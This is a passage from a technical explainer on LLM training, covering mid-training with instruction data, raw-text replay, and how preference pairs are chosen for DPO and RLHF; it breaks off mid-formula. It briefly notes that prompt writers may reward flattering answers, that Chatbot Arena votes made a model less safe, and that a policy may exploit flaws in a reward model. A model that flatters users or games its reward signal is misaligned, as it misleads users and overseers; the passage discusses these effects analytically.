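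Mid-training is the phase between pretraining and post-training. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the developer mixes general text with more carefully selected material, typically code, mathematics, better web pages and examples in instruction format. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) describes the phase as usually shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, and cites models for which it made up between 2% and 20% of training. Olmo 3's second stage, which uses more carefully selected material, is an example of mid-training. Developers often lower the learning rate (the size of each update) during this phase, so "decay" and "cooldown" can also refer to it.

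### Two endings for one pretraining run

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, ran a controlled test of instruction data in this phase at the Chinese video company Bilibili. They trained two copies of a pretraining checkpoint of a 1.9-billion-parameter model for 50,000 more steps while the learning rate fell. One copy was trained only on natural text, with a larger share of books, papers and encyclopedias than before. The other copy's mixture was 7% instruction data.

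| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions, multiple choice) | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| C-Eval (the same kind of test in Chinese) | 43.61 | 52.41 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science, multiple choice) | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation) | 63.21 | 57.80 |
| GSM8K (school maths, written answers) | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.20 | 18.29 |

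At the team's standard batch of 4 million tokens, 50,000 steps come to 200 billion tokens. Even a 7% share of that is about 14 billion tokens, compared with 750,000 in LIMA's whole dataset.

The team also released two finished base models, one trained with instruction data in the last phase and one without. The first averaged 64.92 on six tests, and the second averaged 50.61. Llama-2-13B, which is nearly seven times as large, averaged 57.51, so only the model trained with instruction data scored higher. Li and colleagues note that public reports rarely mention whether pretraining included instruction data.

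### Ability or familiarity with the test

Judging by the scores, a good deal of the improvement in the model trained with instruction data seems to have come from getting better at taking tests rather than from becoming more capable.

The team scored ARC and HellaSwag with two methods and kept the higher result. The first measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each option after the question. The second shows the model the full question, including the options, and measures the probability of each option's letter. The second method helps little if a model has never learned to reply with a letter, but a model that has seen thousands of quiz questions can use it to compare the options. This may be why ARC-Challenge rose by 17 points and MMLU by only 7.

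The HellaSwag results are stranger. Instruction data lowered the score by 5 points in the controlled pair but raised it by 18 in the released pair, from 62.63 to 80.69. The released models had a longer final phase, but a general ability to pick sensible continuations seems unlikely to fall in one pair and rise so much in the other. The score probably depends on which examples went into the mixture, or on which scoring method gave the higher result.

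GSM8K requires written answers, so multiple-choice letters cannot explain the gain there, but format still might. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed only 545 bytes to bring out most of a much larger model's score on the same test, and a rise from 13 to 29 could have a similar cause. The gain could also come from practice on near-identical problems. Li and colleagues cite the developers of the Skywork model, who observed that some models' pretraining data seemed to include GSM8K's training problems, or even its test problems. A model does learn something from such practice, but less than its score suggests.

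Li and colleagues compared the two copies only as base models. Comparing them again after identical SFT would help show whether the 7% taught only the format of the tests. If it did, SFT would teach the other copy the same format, and most of the gap would close.

### Whether the gains last

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, an experiment at NVIDIA, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each and followed them through post-training. One was trained only on general text, code and mathematics. The others got a fifth of their tokens from question-and-answer reasoning data, using a small curated set of 1.2 million long solutions, a large and varied set of 336 billion tokens, or both. Every model then went through SFT on the curated set.

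| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.70 | 29.92 |
| Small and curated | 54.98 | 37.33 |
| Large and varied | 64.09 | 46.70 |
| Both | 64.07 | 50.95 |

The two columns come from different tests, and the later tests are much harder, so scores can only be compared within a column. SFT did not close the gap. The team then trained the top and bottom models with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, and they averaged 56.66 and 37.92 respectively.

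The advantage Akter and colleagues report lasted through post-training, which is the more important claim. They also describe it as widening at every stage, but on the eight tests they used after both SFT and reinforcement learning, the gap shrank from 20.8 points after SFT to 18.7 after reinforcement learning, the last stage.

Some of the gap again seems to come from a difference in the models' ability to produce answers. After SFT, the model without early reasoning data scored 15.9% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, where guessing would get 25%. A model can do worse than guessing if it often fails to reach a usable answer, which is quite possible when its SFT examples average more than 10,000 tokens. The same model's MMLU score fell from 61.7 after pretraining to 52.1 after SFT and 41.1 after reinforcement learning, although the testing method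 changed along the way. The model with both kinds of reasoning data rose from 65.4 to 72.9 over the same stages.

The gap on competition mathematics is harder to explain away, because the answers to AIME problems are whole numbers and guessing is nearly useless. On the 2024 problems, the model given reasoning data early in training scored 45.2% after reinforcement learning, while the other scored 12.3%. The same post-training did not give the second model the ability that the first had gained from the early data. That ability may be reasoning, or it may be carrying a long solution through to the end, but the distinction matters less to a developer than the fact that the advantage lasted through post-training.

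The team also tested whether the weaker model could catch up with twice as much SFT data. Its average rose to 34.01, still below the 37.33 of the model with the small curated set in pretraining. But that model had seen more reasoning data. Its pretraining included 200 billion tokens of it, while doubling the SFT data added 4.8 million samples, or about 48 billion tokens if each ran to 10,000. The experiment shows that a developer cannot make up for missing reasoning data with a much smaller amount later, but it does not establish that 200 billion tokens are worth more early than late.

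The comparison between the small and large sets has a similar weakness. Akter and colleagues conclude that variety matters most in pretraining and quality matters most in SFT. But filling 200 billion tokens from 1.2 million solutions of that length would mean training on each one about 16 times, so the small set may have done poorly because of the repetition.

Their evidence on SFT is cleaner. Doubling the amount of SFT data that was varied but uneven in quality hardly changed the average score and lowered the maths score from 28.4 to 23.5. Keeping only the examples with the longest answers, about 2% of that dataset, raised the maths score to 61.0. It also lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions such as word limits, from 57.6 to 39.9.

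The models trained on the large set and on the combined set scored almost the same after pretraining, at 64.09 and 64.07. After identical SFT, the model trained on the combined set was more than four points ahead, which is a reason for developers to be wary of choosing between base models on their test scores.

Better raw text can also have lasting effects. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) presents a method for selecting web documents during pretraining by how much each would help on a small target set. In this experiment, the target set was 721 high-quality educational pages and contained no instruction data. Fan and Jaggi fine-tuned 720-million-parameter models on the Tülu 3 instruction data for one to five passes and evaluated them in chat format on seven reasoning tests. After every pass, the models pretrained on selected documents scored 2.0 to 4.8 points higher than the one pretrained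 on randomly drawn documents.

On IFEval, however, all the models did about equally well. The model trained on random documents reached 35.9 at its best, and those trained on documents that DAiSy selected reached 36.8 to 37.3. Selecting better documents improved what the models could answer but did not noticeably improve their instruction following, which rose steadily during SFT regardless of the pretraining data. A simpler approach, training on a ready-made collection of educational pages, achieved much of the same gain. It reached 50.39 in chat format, compared with 51.19 for the best selected run and 46.62 for random documents.

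### Which data helps, and when

Liu and colleagues studied what makes mid-training data useful. They trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, mostly web text, and blended in one kind of specialised data partway through. They then fine-tuned each model on four datasets and measured its loss on held-out examples. For the largest model, the code mixture reduced the loss on Python by 0.286, which lowered perplexity by about a quarter. The maths mixture reduced the loss on GSM8K by 0.091. The code mixture helped little with maths, and the maths mixture gave no benefit on code.

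FLAN, a collection of language tasks in instruction format, barely changed the loss. The difference was at most 0.002, even on the LIMA data, where an effect was most likely. But FLAN made up only 5% of the mixture over the last third of training, or about 2 billion tokens, while the code models saw about 23 billion tokens of code. The study also measured only loss, which can miss changes in behaviour, as it did with LIMA.

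The team explains the pattern with a measure called proximity advantage:

$$\text{PA}(M \to T) = \text{prox}(M, T) - \text{prox}(\text{C4}, T).$$

Here $M$ is the mid-training mixture, $T$ the fine-tuning dataset and C4 the web text. The function $\text{prox}$ compares how often each token occurs in two datasets. A positive value means that the mixture resembles the fine-tuning data more closely than ordinary web text does. In the smallest models, this crude measure correlated at 0.87 with the improvement after fine-tuning. Web text already contains plenty of the kind of English found in LIMA's answers, so mid-training has little difference to make up there, whereas Python code is very different from web text.

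Mid-training can also protect what the model already knows. Let $J_P$ be the loss on pretraining text, $J_T$ the loss on the fine-tuning data, $\theta_k$ the parameters after $k$ steps of fine-tuning and $\eta$ the step size. If the steps are small enough, the rise in $J_P$ over the whole of fine-tuning satisfies

$$\Delta_P \leq -\eta \sum_{k} \big\langle \nabla J_P(\theta_k), \nabla J_T(\theta_k) \big\rangle + L_P\,\eta\,\big(J_T(\theta_0) - J_T^{*}\big),$$

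where $J_T^{*}$ is the lowest possible fine-tuning loss and $L_P$ limits how sharply the slope of $J_P$ can change. The sum adds to forgetting whenever the two datasets pull the parameters in opposing directions. The last term depends on how far the model has to travel. A model that already knows some Python starts fine-tuning with a lower $J_T(\theta_0)$, so the bound on the damage is tighter. This is only an upper limit, but the maths mixture behaved as the formula suggests: after fine-tuning on GSM8K, the largest model's loss on web text was 3.018, compared with 3.134 without mid-training.

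Timing mattered as much as quantity. In the smaller models, a mixture with 80% code gave the best results when it started early but did worse than one with 10% code when it started late. Switching entirely to code late in training also did worse than blending in 20% from near the beginning, even though the model that switched had seen about twice as much code by the end. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should keep general text in the mixture, but their comparison changed both the starting point and the proportion of code, so some of the difference may come from timing alone. With the early start, the code phase took up nine-tenths of the run, so "mid-training" is a loose description of it.

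Early instruction data can also do harm. In *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They started with a 1.4-billion-parameter text model that was 80% of the way through pretraining and trained it on 28 billion more tokens, 90% text and 10% images with captions. In some runs they replaced captions with image instruction data. All the models then went through the same instruction fine-tuning. The runs with no instruction data before fine-tuning had the best vision-language scores, although text-only scores seemed to benefit from the early instruction data.

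Keh and colleagues suggest overfitting as one possible cause. Another is that the instruction examples replaced some of the captions, which were the model's only broad source of information about images. Akter and colleagues replaced a fifth of a general corpus, but the corpus was so large that enough general data remained. Developers who add instruction data early should therefore check what data it replaces.

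### Raw text during post-training

Mixing in the other direction is older. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning in 2022, the model got worse at some things GPT-3 had done well, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called such losses an alignment tax. To reduce it, they added a third term to the RLHF objective:

$$ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

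The new term is the negative of the pretraining loss on texts $z$ from GPT-3's original corpus. At each step the team computed one gradient from the rewards and another from the raw text, multiplied the second by $\gamma = 27.8$, and applied both. They used eight pretraining examples for every response the model wrote during reinforcement learning.

Adding the raw-text term reduced the drop in scores on all the affected tests without making contractors like the answers less. The model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but remained behind on reading comprehension and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not restore the lost scores, even with $\beta$ at 100 times its usual value, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty probably failed because it applies only to responses the policy writes to the training prompts, whereas the raw-text term applies to everything the corpus covers.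 If none of the training prompts asks for a translation from French, for example, the penalty does little to stop the model's French from getting worse.

Forgetting is still a problem in newer experiments. In Fan and Jaggi's runs, the loss on educational web pages rose with every pass through the Tülu 3 data. Replaying raw text is still one of the remedies, now often during SFT. Liu and colleagues cite Bethune and colleagues (2025), who found that forgetting follows a predictable curve based on model size, the amount of fine-tuning data and the percentage of replayed text. Liu and colleagues see replay as compatible with mid-training, since mid-training prepares the model before fine-tuning and replay restrains it during fine-tuning.

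Replay has drawbacks, as the Index chat model shows. Li and colleagues compared SFT runs that used only instruction data with one that drew 40% of its tokens from the pretraining corpus. They scored the results out of 3 on an internal test. Both runs in the table began with the optimizer state from pretraining, meaning the running averages the training algorithm keeps of past updates.

| Category | Without replay | With 40% replay |
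|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.943 | 1.807 |
| Knowledge | 2.192 | 1.938 |
| Maths and reasoning | 1.661 | 1.414 |
| Open-ended questions | 1.498 | 2.353 |
| Writing | 1.893 | 2.243 |
| Riddles | 1.718 | 1.821 |
| Overall | 1.818 | 1.929 |

The team adopted replay because it raised the overall score, but the knowledge score fell, even though replay is meant to protect knowledge. Nearly all the gain came from open-ended questions and writing, perhaps because raw text kept the model's prose from narrowing to the style of the instruction data. For a developer building a maths tutor, the same table would be an argument against replay. The results come from one small model and an in-house test, so the safer lesson is to check each category separately before choosing how much raw text to include.

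### What "base model" now means

A "base model" may no longer have been trained only on raw text, which affects how well older results apply to newer models. Repeating the LIMA experiment with a base model that has already seen 14 billion tokens of instructions would be easier, but it would prove much less about what models learn from raw text. The finding that models need few examples to learn format may well still hold, but researchers running a new experiment have to establish what the model was already trained on.

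The apparent value of SFT data changes too. If SFT brought both Index checkpoints to 55 on MMLU, the same dataset would seem to add 11 points to one and 4 to the other. A developer who compared instruction datasets across papers by their gain over the base model could easily pick the wrong one.

One way around this is to use a checkpoint from before mid-training, if one is public. Li and colleagues released one from before the learning rate fell, and Olmo 3's are also available. Without such a checkpoint, a developer can give the base model the kettle question twice, once as plain text and once in the chat template. If the model answers neatly and produces the end-of-turn token, it was almost certainly trained on instruction data. A model that fails this test may still have been trained on instruction examples in another template. The most informative way to choose between two base models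 is to give both the same SFT and compare the results, as the two NVIDIA models that tied at 64 illustrate.

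## Choosing the prompts and the responses to compare

Once SFT has produced a model that attempts every request, a developer can start building preference pairs. Before annotators judge anything, the developer chooses which prompts to use and which responses to compare. Annotators can only choose between the responses they are shown, so these choices limit what a model can learn from the labels.

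### Where the prompts come from

Prompts taken from user logs are real requests, complete with typos and missing context. But they may contain private details, and because they come in the proportions users send, they include few examples of rare but important requests. Prompts written for the dataset can fill those gaps, though they cover only what the writers thought of.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, combines the two. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share. The safety prompts come from an existing research collection, and the team wrote its own prompts for questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The team chose among the user requests by using one model to rate quality and another to identify the topic, then inspecting the results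 by hand. It also checked for overlap with twenty common tests. Training prompts need the same overlap check, because otherwise a model may be trained on questions that are later used to test it.

The prompts that the policy responds to during reinforcement learning need no labels, so developers can easily add more. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that adding prompts close to the target task could help when the target was mathematics, but made little or no difference to the average score across all the paper's tests.

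Difficulty matters because two equally good or equally bad responses give an annotator little to go on. Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. The chance that $N$ samples include at least one right answer and one wrong one is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

| Model's success rate | 2 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 2% | 8% |
| 10% or 90% | 18% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |

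Prompts that the model gets right about half the time are the most likely to yield both a correct and an incorrect response to compare. Sampling more responses makes many moderately easy and moderately hard prompts usable too. The success rate depends on the model as well as the prompt. A model may answer a question correctly 10% of the time before a round of training and 90% of the time after it, so developers need to measure difficulty again as the model improves.

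### Conversations, and who should judge them

In multi-turn conversations, annotators usually compare replies only at the last turn. Lambert describes an alternative in which they compare replies at every turn and the conversation continues from the one they choose. Each turn becomes a training example, with everything before it as the prompt. This produces more pairs per conversation, but long conversations may dominate the dataset. If the conversation always continues from the better reply, the dataset will also contain few examples of recovering from a bad one.

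Another decision is whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the responses. The writer knows what the request meant, but may favour a response that flatters them or agrees with a mistaken premise, which would train the model to flatter and agree. Lambert treats this as an open question and credits the researcher John Schulman with inspiring it.

In one study, training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors wrote their own prompts and voted between two models' answers, made a model less safe. Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with DPO on a range of preference datasets. Its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 after training on the site's 2023 votes and to 58.1 after training on its 2024 votes. No other dataset took the score below 89.5. The team suggests that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. A visitor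 who types a harmful request presumably wants it fulfilled, and so votes against a refusal. The experiment cannot separate the effect of such votes from that of the kind of people who visited the site or the prompts they brought.

Using a separate judge makes live conversations awkward, because the writer has to wait for a verdict before replying. One solution is to save both responses, let the writer continue from either, and have the judge compare them later.

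### What each method needs from the responses

The responses can come from the model in training (on-policy data), from a pool of other models (off-policy data), or from a mixture. A pool offers more variety and may contain better answers than the model could write, but many of its responses will be unlike anything the model would produce.

That mismatch affects RLHF and DPO differently. In RLHF, the preference pairs only have to make the reward model accurate on the responses the policy generates during training. If the pairs come from models very different from the policy, the reward model has to extrapolate, and training may push the policy towards responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

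*RewardBench 2* used each of 17 reward models to train Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. Before PPO, the SFT model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models built on checkpoints closely related to the SFT model, and trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO, raised its average to about 60.3, the score of Tülu 3's DPO model. These reward models produced similar results whether they scored 50 or 68 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

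Reward models that started from a different checkpoint than the policy did much worse, and often failed to improve the policy at all, even though some of them had the highest benchmark scores. The best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8, compared with 68.2 for the best one built on Tülu 3's SFT model, so a developer choosing by score would have picked the wrong starting point. This happened even though both starting models descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The team left out reward models with a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so it did not test less closely related models.

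The same reward models were still useful for choosing among finished answers. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with how well each one picked the best of 16 samples from the Tülu 3 SFT model. Perhaps a reward model from another lineage can rank the SFT model's initial responses but becomes less accurate as PPO changes the policy's responses. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) had similarly reported that a higher score on reward-model benchmarks did not reliably lead to a better model after reinforcement learning.

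Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained only on the Skywork dataset and PPO used Tülu 3's prompts. The team attributes the drop to the difference in prompts. But the Tülu 3 data also contained responses from the Tülu 3 SFT model, so the difference in responses could be part of the cause.

### The coverage theorem

In DPO, if the policy begins to write something that the dataset does not contain, the loss gives no direct verdict on it. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, state this as a theorem. Let $\mathcal{D}_u$ be the distribution that supplies the prompts and response pairs before labelling, and let its support be the set of responses that can appear in it. For a high-reward response $y_h$ to a prompt $x$,

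$$\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y_h \mid x) = \pi_{\theta_t}(y_h \mid x) \quad \text{if } y_h \notin \text{supp}(\mathcal{D}_u).$$

In words, a step of DPO training does not change the probability of a good response that can never appear in the data.

The reason is easiest to see in a toy model with a separate adjustable score for each response, where higher scores mean higher probabilities. The DPO margin for a pair depends only on the scores of its two responses, so no pair ever moves the score of a third. (The third response's probability could still shift a little, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.)

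In a real language model, however, all responses share the same parameters, so raising the probability of "boil some vinegar and water in it" probably also raises that of "use vinegar, then rinse". The theorem ignores this generalisation between responses. Taken literally, it would make DPO nearly useless, since a user will almost never receive a response that matches one in the dataset word for word. In practice, it is useful as a warning that where the data contain no good responses, the developer is relying entirely on generalisation and cannot tell from the DPO loss whether it is working.

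For responses that do appear, Pan and colleagues also show that training raises a response's probability if it wins more often in the data than the policy predicts, and lowers it if it wins less often. At the start, the policy predicts a 50% chance for every pair, so a response that wins 70% of its comparisons becomes more likely at first. If later training takes the prediction to 80%, the same response starts to become less likely, even though it is good. This result also ignores generalisation.

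### On-policy and off-policy pairs compared

Experiments are needed to show how far generalisation reaches. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained three models with DPO for two rounds. The off-policy pairs used the responses in UltraFeedback, which came from a pool of models, and the on-policy pairs used responses from the model being trained. PairRM, a model judge, labelled both kinds of pair, so the labels followed the same standard. The table gives each model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which another model judge compares the model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers.

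| Preference training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

In the first round, on-policy data was three times as effective as off-policy data for Llama, but less than half as effective for Zephyr. Llama had already been through Meta's preference training, while this version of Zephyr had only been through SFT. Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality responses close to its own. The explanation based on coverage is similar. Zephyr's own samples probably included few good answers, and the off-policy pool supplied some. After one round on the pool, Zephyr could write better answers itself,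 and on-policy data then added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for more off-policy data.

Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, barely improved with either kind. Its changes are mostly around a point, which is too little to support a conclusion.

*CroCo* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a model's own responses. After DPO on its own responses, the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings. When it was trained on responses from aya-3B instead, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. The paper attributes the difference to the source of the responses, not their quality, because aya-3B itself improved in 11 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses. That argument is not conclusive, since responses good enough to improve a 3-billion-parameter model may do little to improve one three times its size.

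Training can benefit from a dataset that is only partly on-policy. Pan and colleagues kept strong chosen responses from existing data and replaced some of the rejected ones with samples from the model being trained. With 10% on-policy data, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, and with 20% it was 39.2. With weak chosen responses, the same 10% raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7. However, with the strong chosen responses, adding on-policy data lowered the TruthfulQA score by about two points.

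In a separate run, the team sampled every rejected response afresh from the policy and kept the chosen ones fixed. That scored 37.6, while plain SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8. The team shows mathematically that the two procedures are nearly the same when $\beta$ is small. The key step is that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

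When the rejected responses are random samples from the model being trained, making them less likely has no effect on average, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1. Nearly all the training signal comes from the chosen responses. The model learns more from a rejected response that somebody picked because it was bad, so developers should not use the model's random samples as rejected responses without judging them.

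### PPO and DPO on the same data

If scoring fresh samples is an advantage, PPO should beat DPO when both start from the same model and use the same pairs. Ivison and colleagues ran this comparison in 2024 with Tülu 2, using at most 60,908 pairs from each dataset. The SFT model averaged 56.8 on their tests.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
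| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO in every comparison, but by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of dataset mattered far more: the best and worst datasets differed by 6.3 points for both methods.

Some of the averages for individual skills depend heavily on one dataset. PPO's 2.3-point lead on safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other. PPO was 2.5 points behind on truthfulness, mostly because of an 8-point deficit on Nectar, but it was ahead on UltraFeedback. Its 2.9-point lead in coding was more consistent and appeared on all five datasets.

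The DPO runs in this comparison used other models' responses, which suits DPO least. Tülu 3's preference data included some of its SFT model's own responses, and in the later *RewardBench 2* experiments most of the well-matched PPO runs only equalled the Tülu 3 DPO model. Better data may therefore give DPO much of the benefit that PPO gets from fresh sampling, although the best PPO run in those experiments still beat the DPO model.

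### Taking the best of several samples

Two random samples may both be mediocre. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the developer instead draws $N$ responses and uses the best as the chosen response and either the worst or a random one of the rest as the rejected response. The chance of getting at least one response from the top tenth of what the model can write rises from 19% with two samples to 81% with 16.

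Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied what such pairs teach a reward model. Let $F(x,y)$ be the share of the model's responses to $x$ that are no better than $y$. In a simplified version, where the rejected response is an independent sample, the gap between the rewards that the reward model would learn for $y$ and $y'$ is

$$N \log \frac{F(x,y)}{F(x,y')} + B_N,$$

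where $B_N$ stays within fixed limits as $N$ grows. If one response is better than 90% of the model's output and another is better than 45%, each extra sample widens the gap by about 0.69. Wider gaps are easier to learn from a limited number of labels.

However, a large $N$ narrows the range of comparisons. Nearly every chosen response is near the top of the quality range, so the reward model is seldom trained on pairs of middling responses. In simulations with 131,072 pairs, $N = 2$ beat $N = 8$ by up to 10 percentage points, but the larger $N$ did better with small datasets.

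The team then trained reward models on responses to UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$. The difference shrank with larger datasets, but a small $N$ never overtook a large one, although it had in the simulations. Using the worst response as the rejected one helped when there were few pairs but made little difference when there were many.

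Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce. For human annotation, this advice depends on what counts as a label. In their experiments, an existing reward model picked the best response, which took almost no effort. They write that people could find the best of $N$ with about $\log_2 N$ comparisons in a knockout tournament, but that is the number of rounds. The tournament takes $N - 1$ comparisons, or 15 for 16 responses. The 2,048 pairs would therefore require 30,720 human comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs they replace. Even if annotators could pick the best response directly from a list, they would have to read twice as many responses. A large $N$ saves human effort only if a less laborious method narrows the field first, or if people can compare the options at a glance, as with images.

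On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring responses to the pool improved the reward model, while adding more high-scoring ones made it considerably worse. A reward model that has to tell harmful answers from acceptable ones needs training examples near the boundary between them.

### Which pairs are worth labelling

Generating a response usually costs far less than having a person judge it. A developer can therefore generate many responses to each prompt and send only the most useful pairs to annotators. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a rule for choosing them. Let $J$ be the RLHF objective, $\pi^{*}$ the best policy, and $\hat{\pi}_n$ the policy that DPO learns from $n$ labelled pairs. Under their assumptions, with enough pairs and high probability,

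$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat{\pi}_n) \leq \frac{C}{n}\,\text{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma_D$ measures how strongly the DPO margins of the selected pairs respond to changes in the model's parameters, and $I$ measures how strongly the policy's own probabilities respond to the same changes. Here $\dagger$ marks a form of matrix inverse, $\text{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, and $C$ is a constant. The bound is large when the policy's behaviour depends on something that the selected pairs hardly test. A pair of near-identical responses, for example, provides almost no information, however carefully someone labels it. The developer can estimate both matrices from the SFT model before buying any labels.

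In simulations, this rule clearly beat choosing pairs at random. Choosing the responses the model was most likely to write did worst, and adding more labels barely improved its results. On-policy sampling keeps the data relevant, but the model's most likely responses are not necessarily the most informative ones to compare.

Han and colleagues tested their rule on language models in two small experiments. The first trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from 175 pairs, and selecting the prompts or the responses by the rule gave a better balance between reward and distance from the reference model. The second trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on half or more of the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, and a model judge preferred the outputs after training on pairs selected by the rule. Both experiments compared the rule only with arbitrary selection, so it may not beat a simple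 alternative such as pairing the best response with the worst. In the second experiment, they also selected from pairs that people had already labelled, with responses from models other than Pythia.

### Pairs built by rule

For some prompts, a program can decide which response is better. In mathematics, the developer samples several solutions and pairs a correct one with an incorrect one. For instructions with a checkable constraint, Lambert describes prompting a model twice, with and without the constraint. If the full prompt is "Explain how to descale a kettle in exactly three sentences", the second prompt is "Explain how to descale a kettle". The developer then pairs both responses with the full prompt and marks the one that meets the constraint as chosen.

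The rule checks only one property, and the responses may differ in others. A three-sentence answer could leave out the rinsing and still win. To limit this problem, *RewardBench 2* took all the responses to a constrained prompt from the same model and checked by hand that obeying the constraint had not made the answer worse. It dropped constraints that harmed the answers too much, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

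Automatic answer checking can also be unreliable. On user-written maths questions, a simple match would have marked answers wrong because of rounding differences, different units or long answers, so the team verified every maths example by hand. Errors matter less in a training set than in a test set, but a faulty checker makes the same mistake every time, and the model can learn it.

Developers can also ask a model to write a deliberately bad response. For its factuality questions, *RewardBench 2* compared subtle errors that models were instructed to include with errors they made unprompted. The deliberate errors were easier for reward models to detect. Pairs with deliberate errors may therefore train a reward model to recognise those errors without making it much better at catching natural ones. Wrong answers from the model's own samples are more realistic, and Pukdee and colleagues made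 their maths pairs harder still by using the incorrect solution with the highest score.

### Repeated rounds and stale data

On-policy data stops being on-policy as training changes the model, because the model's next responses may no longer resemble those it was trained on. Developers therefore often work in rounds, sampling responses from the latest checkpoint, having people compare them, training on the comparisons, and sampling again. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) is the best-known example, and Lambert counts 14 stages in its data collection. He describes vendors delivering comparisons in weekly batches, with teams hoping to see clear improvement by the fourth or fifth week of a six-week contract. If the model has not improved by then, annotators keep comparing responses from a checkpoint that the team no longer trusts.

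Online DPO takes the idea furthest by generating new responses at every training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become the next pair. People cannot judge responses that quickly, so the method needs a reward model, which DPO was meant to avoid. The human comparisons used to train that reward model can still go out of date.

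In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a second round of off-policy preference training barely improved Llama. A developer without the on-policy result might have concluded that further preference training would not help.

The simplest way to detect stale data earlier is to compare the per-token probability that the policy assigns to the dataset's responses with the probability it assigns to its own new samples. If the gap widens, the policy has moved away from the data. Annotators can also compare new samples with the old chosen responses. If the new samples usually win, DPO is still training the policy to prefer answers worse than those it already writes.

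For RLHF, the most useful check is the reward model's accuracy on a small batch of freshly labelled pairs, because accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset can stay high while accuracy on new responses falls. A batch of 200 pairs gives a standard error of about three percentage points, which is enough to detect a fall from 72% to 60% but not one from 72% to 69%. If the reward keeps rising while people stop preferring the new responses, the reward model may have become less accurate on them, or the policy may have found a flaw that was in the reward model from the start. Fresh labels on the highest-scoring responses help in either case, because they give the reward model examples of its errors.

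## How good the two responses should be, and how far apart

Given several responses to one prompt, a developer could pair the best with the worst, the best with the second best, or one mediocre response with another. Two teams reached different conclusions about which pairs work, although both used DPO on Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model. Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the chosen response need not be better than what the model already writes, as long as the rejected one is worse.

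### The policy that DPO converges to

Pan and colleagues base part of their case on a formula for the end point of DPO training. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the share of chosen responses to prompt $x$ that are $y$, and let $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ be the same share among the rejected responses. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is

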